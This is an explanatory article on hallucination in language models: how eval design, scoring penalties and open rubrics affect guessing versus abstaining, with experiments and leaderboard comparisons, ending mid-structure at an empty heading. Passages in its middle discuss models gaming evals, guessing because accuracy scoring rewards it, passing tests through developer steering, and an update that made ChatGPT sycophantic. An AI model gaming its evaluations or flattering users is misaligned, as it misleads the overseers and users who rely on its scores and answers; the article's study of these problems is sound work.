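# Evals and clearly specified objectives as a control on hallucination in language models

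## What hallucination, objectives and evals are

A hallucination is a false or unsupported statement that a language model presents as fact. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, write false statements as fluently as true ones. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) describes how researchers asked a widely used chatbot for the title of the doctoral dissertation of Adam Tauman Kalai, a member of their team. The chatbot gave three different titles, all wrong.

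Many people who build products on language models treat hallucination as a problem of specification and testing. They think a team should write down exactly what counts as a good answer, test for it, and use the results to decide what to train, release and show to users. Practitioners call such a test an eval. It is hard to tell whether evals are the main control on hallucination, partly because "fewer hallucinations" can mean several different things.

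### How a model produces text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the text so far, it calculates a probability for every possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation. *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them* (Horokh and Rizzo, 2026), a set of notes on a lecture Kalai gave at MIT, describes three steps in making a chatbot. Pre-training adjusts the next-token predictor on a very large body of text. Running that predictor repeatedly gives a base model, a first rough chatbot. Post-training then refines the base model, for instance with human ratings of its answers. One aim of post-training is to get the model to express uncertainty.

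Nothing in the basic loop looks up a fact. The training text also carries no labels marking which statements are true, as OpenAI points out, so pre-training supplies only examples of fluent language. That is enough for spelling and for closing brackets, which follow rules that recur in millions of sentences. A stranger's birthday follows no rule. A model that has met the date once, or never, still assigns probabilities to "March" and "September", and a sentence with the wrong date is exactly as well formed as a sentence with the right one. (Why models go on guessing after post-training has a statistical explanation, which turns largely on how tests score them.)

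### Factual errors and faithfulness errors

A factual error is a false statement about the world. The survey *Large Language Models Hallucination* (Alansari and Luqman, 2025) gives the example of a model naming Jeddah, instead of Riyadh, as the capital of Saudi Arabia.

A faithfulness error is a statement that the supplied source document does not support. In December 2024, an iPhone feature that condenses several news alerts into one line produced a summary of BBC headlines that began "Luigi Mangione shoots himself". The BBC had not reported that Mangione, the suspect in the shooting of UnitedHealthcare's chief executive, had shot himself. According to TheWrap's *Apple AI-Generated News Alert Falsely Claims Luigi Mangione Shot Himself*, the other two items in the summary were accurate.

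That summary was both factually wrong and unfaithful to its source, but an answer can have one fault without the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the hypothetical example of a source text that dates Google's founding to 2001 and a model that answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful to the text. This is a real defect in a tool whose job is to report what a contract or a patient's record contains, because the reader cannot tell when the model has stopped using the document and started relying on something else. A reader can find a faithfulness error by comparing the answer with the document, but finding a factual error requires an outside authority on what is true.

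Researchers do not agree on the labels. An older pair of terms distinguishes intrinsic hallucinations, which contradict the source, from extrinsic ones, which add something the source cannot confirm. *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) defines hallucination more strictly as a mismatch with the evidence the model was supposed to use, and treats factuality as a separate matter. OpenAI defines hallucinations as plausible but false statements, which excludes the true but unfaithful answer about Google. The broad definition, false or unsupported output, covers both kinds of error, but two published rates are comparable only if both tests counted the same kind.

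### Objectives, and the parts of an eval

An objective is a statement of what somebody wants from a system, in the form they use to select, train or instruct it. It can be a sentence in a prompt, such as "answer only from the attached policy, and say so if the policy is silent", or a number that training pushes upward, which engineers call a reward. Objectives written in prose leave a lot open to interpretation. *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, notes that two engineers can read the same specification and disagree about how the system should handle unusual cases. Writing the test forces them to resolve the disagreement.

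An eval is a repeatable test of a model or product. It has four parts: inputs, a criterion, a grader and a summary score. Suppose a shop wants its chatbot to stop inventing return policies. The inputs might be 200 customer questions, including some that the written policy does not cover. The criterion is the condition a good answer has to meet, in this case that every claim about returns appears in the policy. The grader decides whether each answer meets the criterion. The summary score combines the 200 verdicts into one figure, such as the percentage of answers containing an unsupported claim.

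The grader can be a program, a person or another language model. Programs are fast and cheap but brittle; Anthropic describes one that expected the number 96.124991… and marked 96.12 wrong. Human experts give the most trustworthy verdicts but are slow and expensive. A language model used as a grader, called an LLM judge, can handle free-form text at scale, but it makes errors of its own and teams have to check it against human graders. People and LLM judges usually work from a rubric, the written rules for scoring an answer. An open rubric is one stated in the question, so the model being tested has the rules when it answers.

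The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* in 2026. It recommends that evaluators define what they want to measure before they run a test, and then consider whether the test measures it, a property called construct validity. The shop's eval would have poor construct validity if all 200 questions had easy answers in the policy, since invented answers are most likely when the policy doesn't cover the question.

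Outputs also vary from run to run, which customers will notice if they ask the same question on different days, so one pass through the test questions can mislead. Anthropic calculates that a system that succeeds on 75% of attempts at a task will succeed three times in a row only about 42% of the time.

### One hundred questions, four scores

The choice of summary score can decide which model wins. Suppose two models take the same test of 100 factual questions. Model A gets 60 right, gets 36 wrong, and abstains on 4, meaning it declines to answer, for example by saying "I don't know". Model B gets 55 right, gets 9 wrong, and abstains on 36.

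| Score | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | right ÷ all questions | 60% | 55% |
| Error share | wrong ÷ all questions | 36% | 9% |
| Wrong among non-correct responses | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstained) | 36 ÷ 40 = 90% | 9 ÷ 45 = 20% |
| Net score | % right − % wrong | 24 | 46 |

Model A is more accurate than model B but does worse on every other measure. If each right answer earns one point and each wrong answer loses *k* points, A scores 60 − 36*k* and B scores 55 − 9*k*. Accuracy is the case where *k* is zero, so wrong answers carry no penalty. The two scores are equal when *k* is 5/27, or about 0.19, so anyone who thinks a false answer does at least a fifth as much harm as a right answer does good should prefer B.

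Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a public leaderboard, reports the figure in the third row as the "hallucination rate", with partly right answers included in the denominator. The rate measures how often a model gives a false answer when it fails to give the right one, not how often it gives a false answer overall. Model A gave 36 false answers in 100, but a reader could easily take its rate of 90% to mean that nine answers in ten are false. A third model with 90 right answers, 9 wrong and 1 abstention would also have a rate of 90%, despite making a quarter of A's errors. The term "hallucination rate" is therefore unclear without a stated denominator.

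Net score also assumes that a wrong answer loses as much as a right one gains. If a model has probability *p* of being right, answering scores *p* − (1 − *p*) on average and abstaining scores zero, so answering raises the expected score whenever *p* is above one half. This cutoff is the confidence threshold. A model can use the threshold well only if it is calibrated, which means that its stated confidence matches how often its answers are right.

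Real models differ in the same way as A and B, and by more. OpenAI compared two of its own models on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% right and 75% wrong, and abstained on 1%. The newer one, gpt-5-thinking-mini, got 22% right and 26% wrong, and abstained on 52%. The older model is slightly more accurate, but its net score is −51, compared with −4 for the newer one.

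### Five places where an eval can act

The most obvious use of an eval is choosing between models. OpenAI recommends that developers use evals, especially when they upgrade or try a new model. Anthropic says that teams with evals can adopt a new model in days, while teams without them face weeks of testing.

The score can also be used in training. In reinforcement learning, the model writes responses to a prompt, a reward signal rates them, and training makes responses like the higher-rated ones more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes this process for ChatGPT, where the signals cover correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer.

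Approving a release is a separate decision. Until the spring of 2025, OpenAI used its hallucination evals more to track progress than to block launches. That spring it withdrew an update that had made ChatGPT flatter users and validate their doubts and anger. It then committed to treating hallucination and other behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch.

At run time, the same kind of check can filter individual answers before a user sees them. Horokh and Rizzo tested such a filter on SimpleQA with four leading models. They asked each model every question twice and had the same model judge whether its two answers agreed. If the answers agreed, the filter returned the first one; otherwise it returned "I don't know". This reduced the number of false answers but also discarded some correct ones.

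The fifth place is monitoring after release. Teams sample real conversations and send doubtful ones to experts. This catches problems that test writers didn't anticipate. But as Anthropic notes, real conversations don't come with reference answers to check against, and users have already encountered a problem by the time the team finds it.

### The claim and its rivals

OpenAI's *How evals drive the next chapter in AI for businesses* (2025) divides the use of evals into three steps, which it calls specify, measure and improve. A small team that includes experts in the business writes down what a great result looks like, reviews 50 to 100 early outputs to sort the failures into types, tests under realistic conditions, and uses what it learns to improve the prompts, the data and the eval itself. OpenAI says that evals used this way can make severe errors rarer, though it gives no figures. Willison's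 *Your AI product needs evals* reports the engineer Hamel Husain's observation that unsuccessful AI products almost always lacked robust evaluation. The observation is suggestive, but it isn't evidence without a count of the successful products that also lacked evals. *Acceptance-Test-Driven Evaluation Protocols for Business-Centric LLM Systems* (2026) builds a whole development process around such tests and includes a plan for checking whether this works better than writing prompts first and testing later.

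Evals and clearly specified objectives have three obvious rivals as the main control on hallucination. One is retrieval, which fetches documents for the model to use so that it need not depend on what it absorbed in training. Retrieval helps with facts the model never learned, but faithfulness errors can still occur, as they did when the Apple feature was given the BBC's headlines. Alansari and Luqman conclude that no single remedy removes hallucination and that combinations of retrieval, prompting, reasoning and training look most promising.

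The second is stronger models, which can answer more questions correctly and so have less need to guess. OpenAI replies that there are questions no model can answer, however capable it is, and that a small model can avoid errors by answering "I don't know". Its SimpleQA figures support this, since the share of wrong answers fell by almost two thirds between the two models while accuracy barely changed.

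Human review is the third. After the Mangione alert, Willison (2024) argued that it is irresponsible to let a language model summarize headlines without a person checking the summaries. That seems right for a news desk, but it is hard to see how anyone could review every notification on every phone. Apple responded in January 2025 with a plan to disable AI summaries of news.

Retrieval changes what the model reads and human review intercepts what it writes, whereas an eval measures how well the model does. A team that adds retrieval will want an eval to find out whether it worked. So the claim that evals are the main control has to mean something like that teams will find and keep the right fixes if they specify objectives and measure results, and will otherwise miss them, whatever tools they have.

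### Why a fall in errors is hard to attribute

An eval measures errors, and they fall when someone acts on the result. Companies rarely make one change at a time, so a before-and-after figure usually can't show which change reduced the errors. The ChatGPT update of April 2025 combined new uses of user feedback, memory and fresher data, each of which had looked beneficial in separate tests. OpenAI's early assessment was that the combination may have made the model worse. When several changes together improve a model, it is just as hard to tell which one was responsible.

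A score can also change when the model stays the same but the test changes. Anthropic reports that its Opus 4.5 model first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test for AI agents. The score rose to 95% after researchers corrected faulty grading and ambiguous tasks and gave the model a less restrictive software framework. Most models score lower on version 1.1 of Artificial Analysis's leaderboard than on the previous version because the company removed questions that had become too easy. Arize, which sells evaluation software, describes another case in *Tips from Anthropic on building agent evals you can trust*. An Anthropic engineer saw a newer model beat its predecessor by nine points, then read the transcripts and found that the newer model had a habit that happened to avoid a bug in the test software. Much of the gain disappeared once he fixed the bug.

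The cleanest remedy is to hold the questions and the grader fixed, change one thing, and randomly assign users or test runs to the old or new version. Even that shows only that the change worked. Crediting the eval also requires reason to think the team would not have made the change without it. A lower error share may also simply mean that the model answers less. Replacing model A with model B removes 27 wrong answers out of 100 and 5 right ones, and a report should include both numbers.

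The last difficulty is Goodhart's law, named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who noticed in the 1970s that statistical regularities tend to break down once policymakers use them for control. It is now usually stated as "when a measure becomes a target, it stops being a good measure." In machine learning it often takes the form of gaming, or raising the score without providing what the score was meant to measure. The crudest way to game an error share is to abstain on every question, since, as Horokh and Rizzo point out, a model that always outputs "I don't know" never hallucinates. Gaming can happen without anyone intending it. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist comments on the safety report for Anthropic's Claude 4 models and describes a process in which developers run the same evals on many snapshots of a model during training and use the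 results to steer it. If they stop when enough of the evals pass, the released model will necessarily pass them, even if the underlying fault remains. Questions that played no part in the training are a better test of whether the fault is gone.

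## Telling a model what a wrong answer costs

Adam Tauman Kalai, Ofir Nachum and Edwin Zhang of OpenAI, with Santosh Vempala of Georgia Tech, argue that language models keep guessing because most tests give credit for a lucky guess and none for "I don't know". They made the argument in an OpenAI preprint in September 2025, and *Nature* published a version with an experiment in April 2026 as *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They propose an open rubric that sets out how errors and abstentions will be scored. The experiment is an unusually clean test of whether a clearer objective reduces hallucination, because one part changes only the wording of the question.

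### Facts that appear only once

At the start of the preprint, the researchers describe asking DeepSeek-V3, an openly available Chinese model, to give Kalai's birthday only if it knew it. On three attempts it answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which were wrong, since Kalai was born in the autumn.

To explain such errors, the preprint starts with the simpler task of sorting statements, half of them valid and half plausible errors, into the two kinds. Any language model can be used for this by counting a statement as valid if the model gives it a probability above a cutoff. Kalai and colleagues prove that a model's rate of false output is at least roughly twice the error rate of this sorter, provided that there are many more ways to be wrong than right and that the model is well calibrated. So if nothing in the training text helps to tell a true birthday from a false one, a model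 that produces birthdays will produce false ones. OpenAI compares this to labelling photographs of pets with their birthdays, which no algorithm can learn to do, even though one can learn to tell cats from dogs.

How often this happens depends on how many facts are rare. The preprint defines the singleton rate as the share of training examples whose question appears, with an answer, exactly once. Alan Turing used the same quantity to estimate how much of a population a sample has missed. If many of the birthdays in a body of text appear only once, many more probably don't appear at all, and the model can only guess at those.

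The bound applies to arbitrary facts, meaning facts that follow no pattern and have no connection with one another. With *N* training examples, it holds with a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *s* − 2/*E* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − δ

Here *s* is the singleton rate, *E* is the smallest number of wrong answers available for any question (364 for a birthday), and the last term, δ, measures how badly calibrated the model is at the cutoff. If 20% of 100 million examples are singletons, the second term subtracts about half a percentage point and the third about one and a half, so a calibrated model will be wrong at least 18% of the time. With only a million examples, the third term grows to almost 12 points and the bound falls below 8%. The preprint's rule of thumb, that 20% singletons mean at least 20% hallucinations, is therefore an approximation for very large bodies of text. The bound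 can't be raised much, because Kalai and colleagues also describe a calibrated learning procedure whose error rate barely exceeds the singleton rate.

The result assumes that the training text contains no errors and that there is only one way to write each fact. Real text violates both assumptions, which should make the problem worse. The result also assumes that the model is well calibrated, and there is reason to expect this right after pre-training. If the model's probabilities were too high or too low on one side of the cutoff, rescaling them would improve its predictions, and training would tend to make that correction. Consistent with this, OpenAI found that GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions after pre-training and less so after reinforcement learning.

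Hallucination can still be avoided in a finished product. A program that answered only from a database and a calculator, and otherwise replied "I don't know", would never hallucinate. It would be a poor model of human language, but a chatbot doesn't have to be a good one. Not all errors come from rare facts. When asked ten times how many Ds are in "DEEPSEEK", DeepSeek-V3 answered 2 or 3, while DeepSeek's reasoning model, R1, spelled the word out and correctly counted one. Correcting that error required a better model, because a change in scoring would not have supplied the answer.

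### Why a guess beats "I don't know"

Post-training could teach a model to abstain when it is unsure. The argument is that it often fails to because plain accuracy scoring rewards guessing. A right answer earns one point, while a wrong answer and a blank both earn nothing. If a model has no information about somebody's birthday and guesses "September 10", it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. Abstaining earns nothing, so guessing always gives a higher expected score. Over thousands of questions, a model that always guesses will outrank an otherwise identical model that abstains when it is unsure.

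Kalai and colleagues examined ten popular benchmarks and found that nine mark answers as right or wrong and give no credit for "I don't know". Those nine include GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, SWE-bench, which tests software repairs, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many fields. The exception is WildBench, where a language model scores each response from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" may score lower than a passable answer that contains a hallucination. Several of the ten also use language models to judge whether an answer is correct, and these graders sometimes accept confident wrong answers.

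The authors conclude that writing another hallucination test will not help much. Their comparison is with chatbots that begin too many replies with "Certainly". One eval can deal with that habit, because a model that drops the word loses nothing on its other tests. A model that learns to abstain loses points almost everywhere. They therefore want the main benchmarks to change their scoring. (Some public leaderboards do already deduct points for errors.)

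The argument establishes an incentive to guess, but not that developers give in to it. OpenAI's own figures are mixed evidence on that question. Its gpt-5-thinking-mini made far fewer errors on SimpleQA than o4-mini but had slightly lower accuracy, so a company that cares about errors can evidently accept a lower accuracy ranking.

### Where guessing stops paying

Suppose a wrong answer loses *L* points. A model with probability *p* of being right scores *p* − *L*(1 − *p*) points on average if it answers and zero if it abstains. Answering gives the higher average score when *p* > *L*(1 − *p*), which rearranges to *p* > *L*/(1 + *L*). With *L* = 1 the threshold is one half, as with the net score. A penalty of 3 raises it to three quarters, and a penalty of 9 raises it to nine tenths.

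| Penalty *L* | Answer only if more confident than | Expected score at 60% confidence | At 80% | At 95% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 50% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.90 |
| 3 | 75% | −0.60 | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| 9 | 90% | −3.00 | −1.00 | 0.50 |

A model that is 80% sure of an answer should give it when the penalty for being wrong is 3 points and abstain when the penalty is 9, so it needs to be told which penalty applies. If the penalty is hidden, a model that answers readily will do best on some tests and one that often abstains will do best on others, and no imperfect model can be best on all of them. If the question states the penalty, a single model can in principle adapt to each test. India's engineering entrance exam and earlier versions of the American SAT likewise told students in the instructions that wrong answers would lose marks.

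The preprint suggests adding a sentence to each question that gives the threshold, the penalty for a wrong answer, and the zero points for "I don't know". (It prints a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold, but its own formula gives 3.) The *Nature* version states the same rule differently. *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (Moon, 2026) reproduces it as an instruction to abstain if the model's probability of being correct is below, say, 75%, with an abstention counted as 75% correct. A right answer then earns 1, a wrong one 0, and an abstention 0.75. These scores create the same incentive as a penalty of 3, because each equals the corresponding preprint score divided by 4, plus 0.75.

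### Four models on SimpleQA

SimpleQA contains 4,326 questions, each with one correct answer. A grader marks every response as correct, incorrect or not attempted, which makes the set convenient for studying abstention. The notes published with the code, *Reproducing the experiments for the paper "Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivises hallucinations"*, list the four models as Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, xAI's Grok 4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. GPT-4.1, an older OpenAI model, graded the responses.

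The researchers asked each model the questions under a closed rubric, where the prompt contained only the question, and under an open rubric, where it also contained the scoring rule. They tested the open rubric with penalties of 0, 1, 3 and 9 for a wrong answer. At a penalty of 0, the rule included an instruction never to abstain and to make a best guess.

They also tried a mitigation, the consistency check that Horokh and Rizzo describe, which asks the model each question twice and returns "I don't know" if the two answers disagree. The check works because a model without the fact tends to guess differently each time, as DeepSeek-V3 did with Kalai's birthday. It misses errors that the model makes every time, such as widespread misconceptions, and it requires at least a second answer and a comparison for every question. The whole experiment cost $2,778.56, of which Grok 4 accounted for about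 $950 and Claude Opus 4.5 for about $154.

Closed-rubric answers don't depend on the penalty, so the researchers collected them once and rescored them at each value of *L*. Readers can therefore calculate the shares of right and wrong answers from the scores in *Nature*. Without the check, OpenAI's model scored about 0.49 at a penalty of 0, so about 49% of its answers were right. The same answers scored 0.05 at a penalty of 1, and the difference of 0.44 is the share that were wrong. The same subtraction gives the shares with the check, and readers can use the shares to estimate the score at any other penalty.

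| OpenAI's model, closed rubric | One answer | With consistency check |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 49% | 42% |
| Wrong | 44% | 14% |
| Abstained | 7% | 44% |
| Score at *L* = 0 | 0.49 | 0.42 |
| Score at *L* = 1 | 0.05 | 0.28 |
| Score at *L* = 3 | −0.83 | about 0 |
| Score at *L* = 9 | −3.47 | −0.84 |

The check removed 30 wrong answers in every hundred questions and lost 7 right ones. Most people would call that a large improvement, but the model's score on an accuracy leaderboard would fall by seven points. With any penalty above 7/30 of a point (about a quarter) per wrong answer, the score would rise instead. This is good evidence for the first part of the paper's argument, that a mitigation that clearly reduces hallucination makes a model look worse under the usual scoring.

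The check is software wrapped around the model, so the gain from it isn't evidence that a better-specified objective changes what the model does. Comparing the open and closed rubrics without the check tests for that. At a penalty of 1, stating the rule raised the score of OpenAI's model from 0.05 to 0.18. If the share of right answers did not go up, the share of wrong ones must have fallen by at least 13 points, from 44% to 31% or less. That is a worthwhile gain for a sentence or two of text, though much smaller than the gain from the check.

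All four models abstained more often as the stated threshold rose, but at the higher penalties of 3 and 9 they all scored below zero, which is worse than if they had never answered. A score below zero at a penalty of 3 means that fewer than three quarters of the answers a model gave were right, so each model answered questions that it should have skipped under the rule.

### Whether models follow the number

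Mohamadi, Wang and Li (2025) found even weaker responses to a stated penalty. In *Honesty over Accuracy*, they told 11 leading models that a wrong answer would lose them 1, 5, 25 or 100 points, allowed them to abstain, and asked them to maximise their expected score. The questions came from GSM8K (school mathematics), MedQA (medical exams) and GPQA. Whatever the penalty, the models typically abstained on fewer than 1% of questions and got more than 10% wrong. With a penalty of 100, a model that gets one answer in ten wrong averages about −9 points a question at best. Mohamadi and colleagues concluded that a prompt can't undo what training has instilled, and then put the penalty into the training.

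One possible explanation is that the models don't know when they are likely to be wrong. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, tested this by asking models to state their confidence with each answer. They varied the penalty *L* from 0.1 to 100 and found that how often the models abstained hardly changed. Telling the models explicitly to use their confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference. They then replaced the models' own decisions with a simple rule that discarded any answer whose stated confidence was below *L*/(1 + *L*).

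On Humanity's Last Exam, at penalties of 10 and above, that rule improved the results of all ten models. GPT-5-mini, for example, went from −0.54 to −0.09 on a scale adjusted for the size of the penalty. So the confidence figures contained information that the models had not used. But all ten models still scored below zero, the score for never answering. The rule depends on accurate confidence figures, and these were often far too high. Gemini 3 Flash's stated confidence differed from its actual accuracy by about 50 points on average.

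Moon's experiments come closest to replicating the *Nature* study because they use its wording and grading template, though on much smaller open models. The main set was 12 versions of four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model). At the 75% threshold, the versions abstained on 20% of questions on average, and all 12 scored below zero. When Moon added one line asking for "only your answer" or the words "I abstain", average abstention rose to 91%.

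That figure alone makes the models look more responsive to the warning than they were. With the extra line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% changed abstention by less than one point. Without the line, abstention fell by 5.5 points as the rule became stricter. In the worst case, a model gave inconsistent decisions on 40% of the questions, declining to answer at one threshold but answering at a higher one, which no fixed estimate of its chances of being right could justify. Changing the wording had far more effect than changing the number. A request to say "I don't know" when the answer was unknown, with no threshold, produced 55% abstention.

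In another test, Moon showed each model its own earlier answer, a stated probability that the answer was right, and the rule. The model then had to choose between giving the answer and abstaining. On a scale where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, scored 0.46 and 0.31, but their abstention rates rose by only about three points when they had to answer questions themselves under a stricter threshold.

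These results make it less certain that the penalty caused the whole rise from 0.05 to 0.18 in the *Nature* experiment. The experiment compared questions that included the scoring rule with bare questions. It didn't test questions that only mentioned that abstaining was allowed, so that mention may account for part of the rise. The leading models abstained more at higher thresholds, unlike Moon's small models, so the stated threshold probably had some effect, though nobody has yet shown how much. The effect may also depend on the kind of question, because a model may detect that a name is unfamiliar more easily than it detects a mistake in its own calculation.

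Applying the threshold outside the model is more dependable, within limits. Moon asked each model in a fresh chat whether its answer was correct, used questions with known answers to turn its replies into realistic probabilities, and kept only the answers above the threshold. At the 50% threshold, this method answered 46% of the questions and got 71% of those right, clearly beating the "I abstain" line. At 75%, neither was clearly better. When Moon adjusted the probabilities on one set of trivia questions and applied them to another set about more obscure subjects, the method did worse than abstaining on everything. A team filtering answers this way needs test questions that resemble its users' questions.

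### Ignorance, incentives and architecture

*Incentives or Ontology?* (2025) disputes the explanation itself. It argues that a language model has no internal mechanism for withholding output and always computes a next token, so its errors aren't "guesses" because it had no alternative. That description of the architecture is right, but a model can still abstain by producing the tokens for "I don't know", as gpt-5-thinking-mini often does on SimpleQA. A stronger objection is that incentives can help only if the model has some usable signal of what it doesn't know. The studies of stated confidence suggest that this signal exists but is unreliable.

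*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) notes that Kalai and colleagues name two contributors to hallucination, the model's lack of the fact and its reward for not abstaining, but don't separate them by experiment. The study proposes to separate them by comparing questions about obscure but real things with questions that have no answer. The model can't retrieve the fact in either case, but the honest reply differs. Until such comparisons are done, it is hard to say what share of hallucinations would disappear if every benchmark changed its scoring.

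Retrieval doesn't remove the incentive to guess either. According to OpenAI's preprint, when a model searches the web and finds nothing conclusive, guessing still earns a higher score on average than admitting uncertainty if answers are graded only on accuracy.

### What users ask for, and what they will accept

Chatbot users seldom say how sure they want an answer to be. Kalai and colleagues accept that the ideal penalty for an error would reflect the harm it is likely to do, and that this harm varies too much between users and applications for such a penalty to be practical in a general test. They argue that a benchmark can instead use an arbitrary or even random confidence threshold, as long as the question states it, because the purpose is to find out whether the model adjusts. They call a model that does so at every threshold behaviourally calibrated, and one can audit this by comparing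 its right and wrong answers across thresholds. A developer can also put the rule in the system message, the standing instructions a chatbot receives before the user's first message. The developer then has to choose one threshold for everyone, although one that suits pub-quiz questions would be dangerously low for questions about drug doses.

Many answers are also partly right and partly wrong. SimpleQA avoids this problem by asking for one fact at a time, but a request for a biography may produce twenty claims. If each has a 95% chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all twenty are true is only 36%. A model that treated any falsehood as an error and applied a 50% threshold would refuse to write the biography, even though on average nineteen of the twenty claims would be correct. The preprint acknowledges that counting degrees of hallucination would be natural here.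 It calls the division into right, wrong and "I don't know" a false trichotomy, but says this is better than a false dichotomy because it leaves room for doubt. A good writer would leave out the shaky claims or mark them as uncertain, and the preprint treats both as legitimate ways to express doubt, but its scoring rule doesn't yet specify how many points a hedge should earn.

The objection that has attracted the most attention is commercial. In Live Science's *Why OpenAI's solution to AI hallucinations would kill ChatGPT tomorrow*, Xing, who lectures at the University of Sheffield, argues that users want confident answers to any question and that companies have little reason to disappoint them. If ChatGPT admitted ignorance even 30% of the time, Xing writes, many users would go elsewhere. The consistency check made OpenAI's model abstain on 44% of SimpleQA, well above that rate. Xing adds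 that judging certainty takes more computation than guessing. The check supports this, since it needs at least two answers for each question.

OpenAI says that an error is worse than an abstention, and that its published guidelines tell models to express uncertainty or ask for clarification rather than give confident information that may be wrong. It also says that a small model with no knowledge of Māori can decline a question in Māori, which takes little computation. Neither point settles whether customers will put up with such responses.

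Xing's 30% is a figure for everyday use, which SimpleQA represents poorly. Its questions are ones that strong models often get wrong, whereas many people ask a chatbot for help with an email or an explanation of something well known. A model could abstain on nearly half of SimpleQA and still rarely say "I don't know" to an ordinary customer. Users' reactions to that answer will also depend on the product. Someone settling an argument over dinner may prefer a guess, but a pharmacist has much more to lose from a confident wrong dose than from having to look it up.

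## Public leaderboards that count false answers

Kalai and colleagues wanted widely watched benchmarks to deduct points for wrong answers. Two public tests released in the months after their preprint penalize models for false output. AA-Omniscience, which the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, uses short factual questions and scores a wrong answer below "I don't know". HalluHard, which academic researchers published in February 2026, requires long answers with citations and checks whether the cited sources support them. Some models do well at avoiding false answers on one test but poorly on the other.

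### How AA-Omniscience works

*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) describes a set of 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, the sciences and the humanities. A program built on OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote the questions from authoritative sources. It kept only those that were hard for models from several laboratories, and revised or discarded ambiguous ones. One question is which JavaScript error a programmer gets by using the delete operator on super.prop. The program discarded a question about when the Python 3.13 documentation was last modified, because it tested knowledge of a particular page rather than the subject.

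Models answer from memory, without documents or web search. The prompt is an instruction to give only the answer, with a note that admitting ignorance is better than getting it wrong. This is close to an open rubric, but it omits the penalty for a wrong answer.

A second language model then grades each reply as correct, partly correct, incorrect or not attempted. If the reference figure for the heating value of coal coke is 24.8, "25" is partly correct and "28.0" is incorrect. The grading can be strict. In one example given to the grader, "1.5" is incorrect because the software version was 1.5.0, so some of the answers graded incorrect are more imprecise than invented.

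The headline figure is the net score. Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that a model could score 0 by refusing every question, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models they tested. None of the models did this, and the lowest attempt rate was 42%. They suggest that a future version could halve the penalty for a wrong answer.

In October 2026 the company replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. Artificial Analysis says it dropped the questions that had become too easy and the 600 it had already published, corrected others and added new ones. It has again published a sample. Artificial Analysis compared the net scores of 86 models on the public and private questions and found a correlation of 0.991 and an average difference of only 0.2 points, so the published questions are a fair sample of the whole. But the comparison was made when version 1.1 was launched,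 too early to establish whether developers would later train on the public questions.

### Two ways to a high net score

At launch, only three models gave more right answers than wrong ones. Anthropic's Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8. xAI's Grok 4 and OpenAI's GPT-5 each answered 39% of the questions correctly, compared with Claude's 36%, but they guessed more often on the rest. In January 2026, VentureBeat reported that Google's Gemini 3 Pro led with a score of 13. By September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had reached 44 on the original version of the test.

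Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led version 1.1 at the start of November 2026 with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. Since Argon wasn't among the top three on net score, it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

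Readers can work out from the published figures how often each model was wrong. Fable 5.1 got 68% right and had a net score of 46, so it got 22% wrong. Gemini 4 Carbon had a net score of 54 and a hallucination rate of 11%, so it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. The same arithmetic works for the earlier leaders.

| Model | Test version | Right | Wrong | Abstained or partly right | Hallucination rate | Net score |
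|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.1 Opus | 1 | 36% | 31% | 33% | 48% | 5 |
| GPT-5 (high) | 1 | 39% | 49% | 12% | 81% | −10 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1 | 54% | 41% | 5% | 88% | 13 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.1 | 68% | 22% | 10% | 69% | 46 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 1.1 | 59% | 5% | 37% | 11% | 54 |

Fable 5.1 scored well mainly because it got so many questions right. When it didn't have the right answer, it usually gave a wrong one instead of abstaining. Gemini 4 Carbon got fewer questions right but declined to answer most of those it would have got wrong. Choosing Carbon over Fable 5.1 means about 17 fewer wrong answers and about 9 fewer right ones per hundred questions. That is a good trade if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good.

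In June 2026, programmers on an online forum discussed a post headed *GPT-5.5 hallucinates 3x more than MIT-licensed GLM-5.2*. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a hallucination rate of 86% and GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, had a rate of 28%, which is where the "3x" comes from. But the rate leaves out correct answers. If GPT-5.5 had got 60% right and GLM-5.2 had got 30% right, their error shares would have been 34% and 20%, a ratio of less than two. (OpenAI's own tests gave a different picture of GPT-5.5.)

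### A rate of 1%

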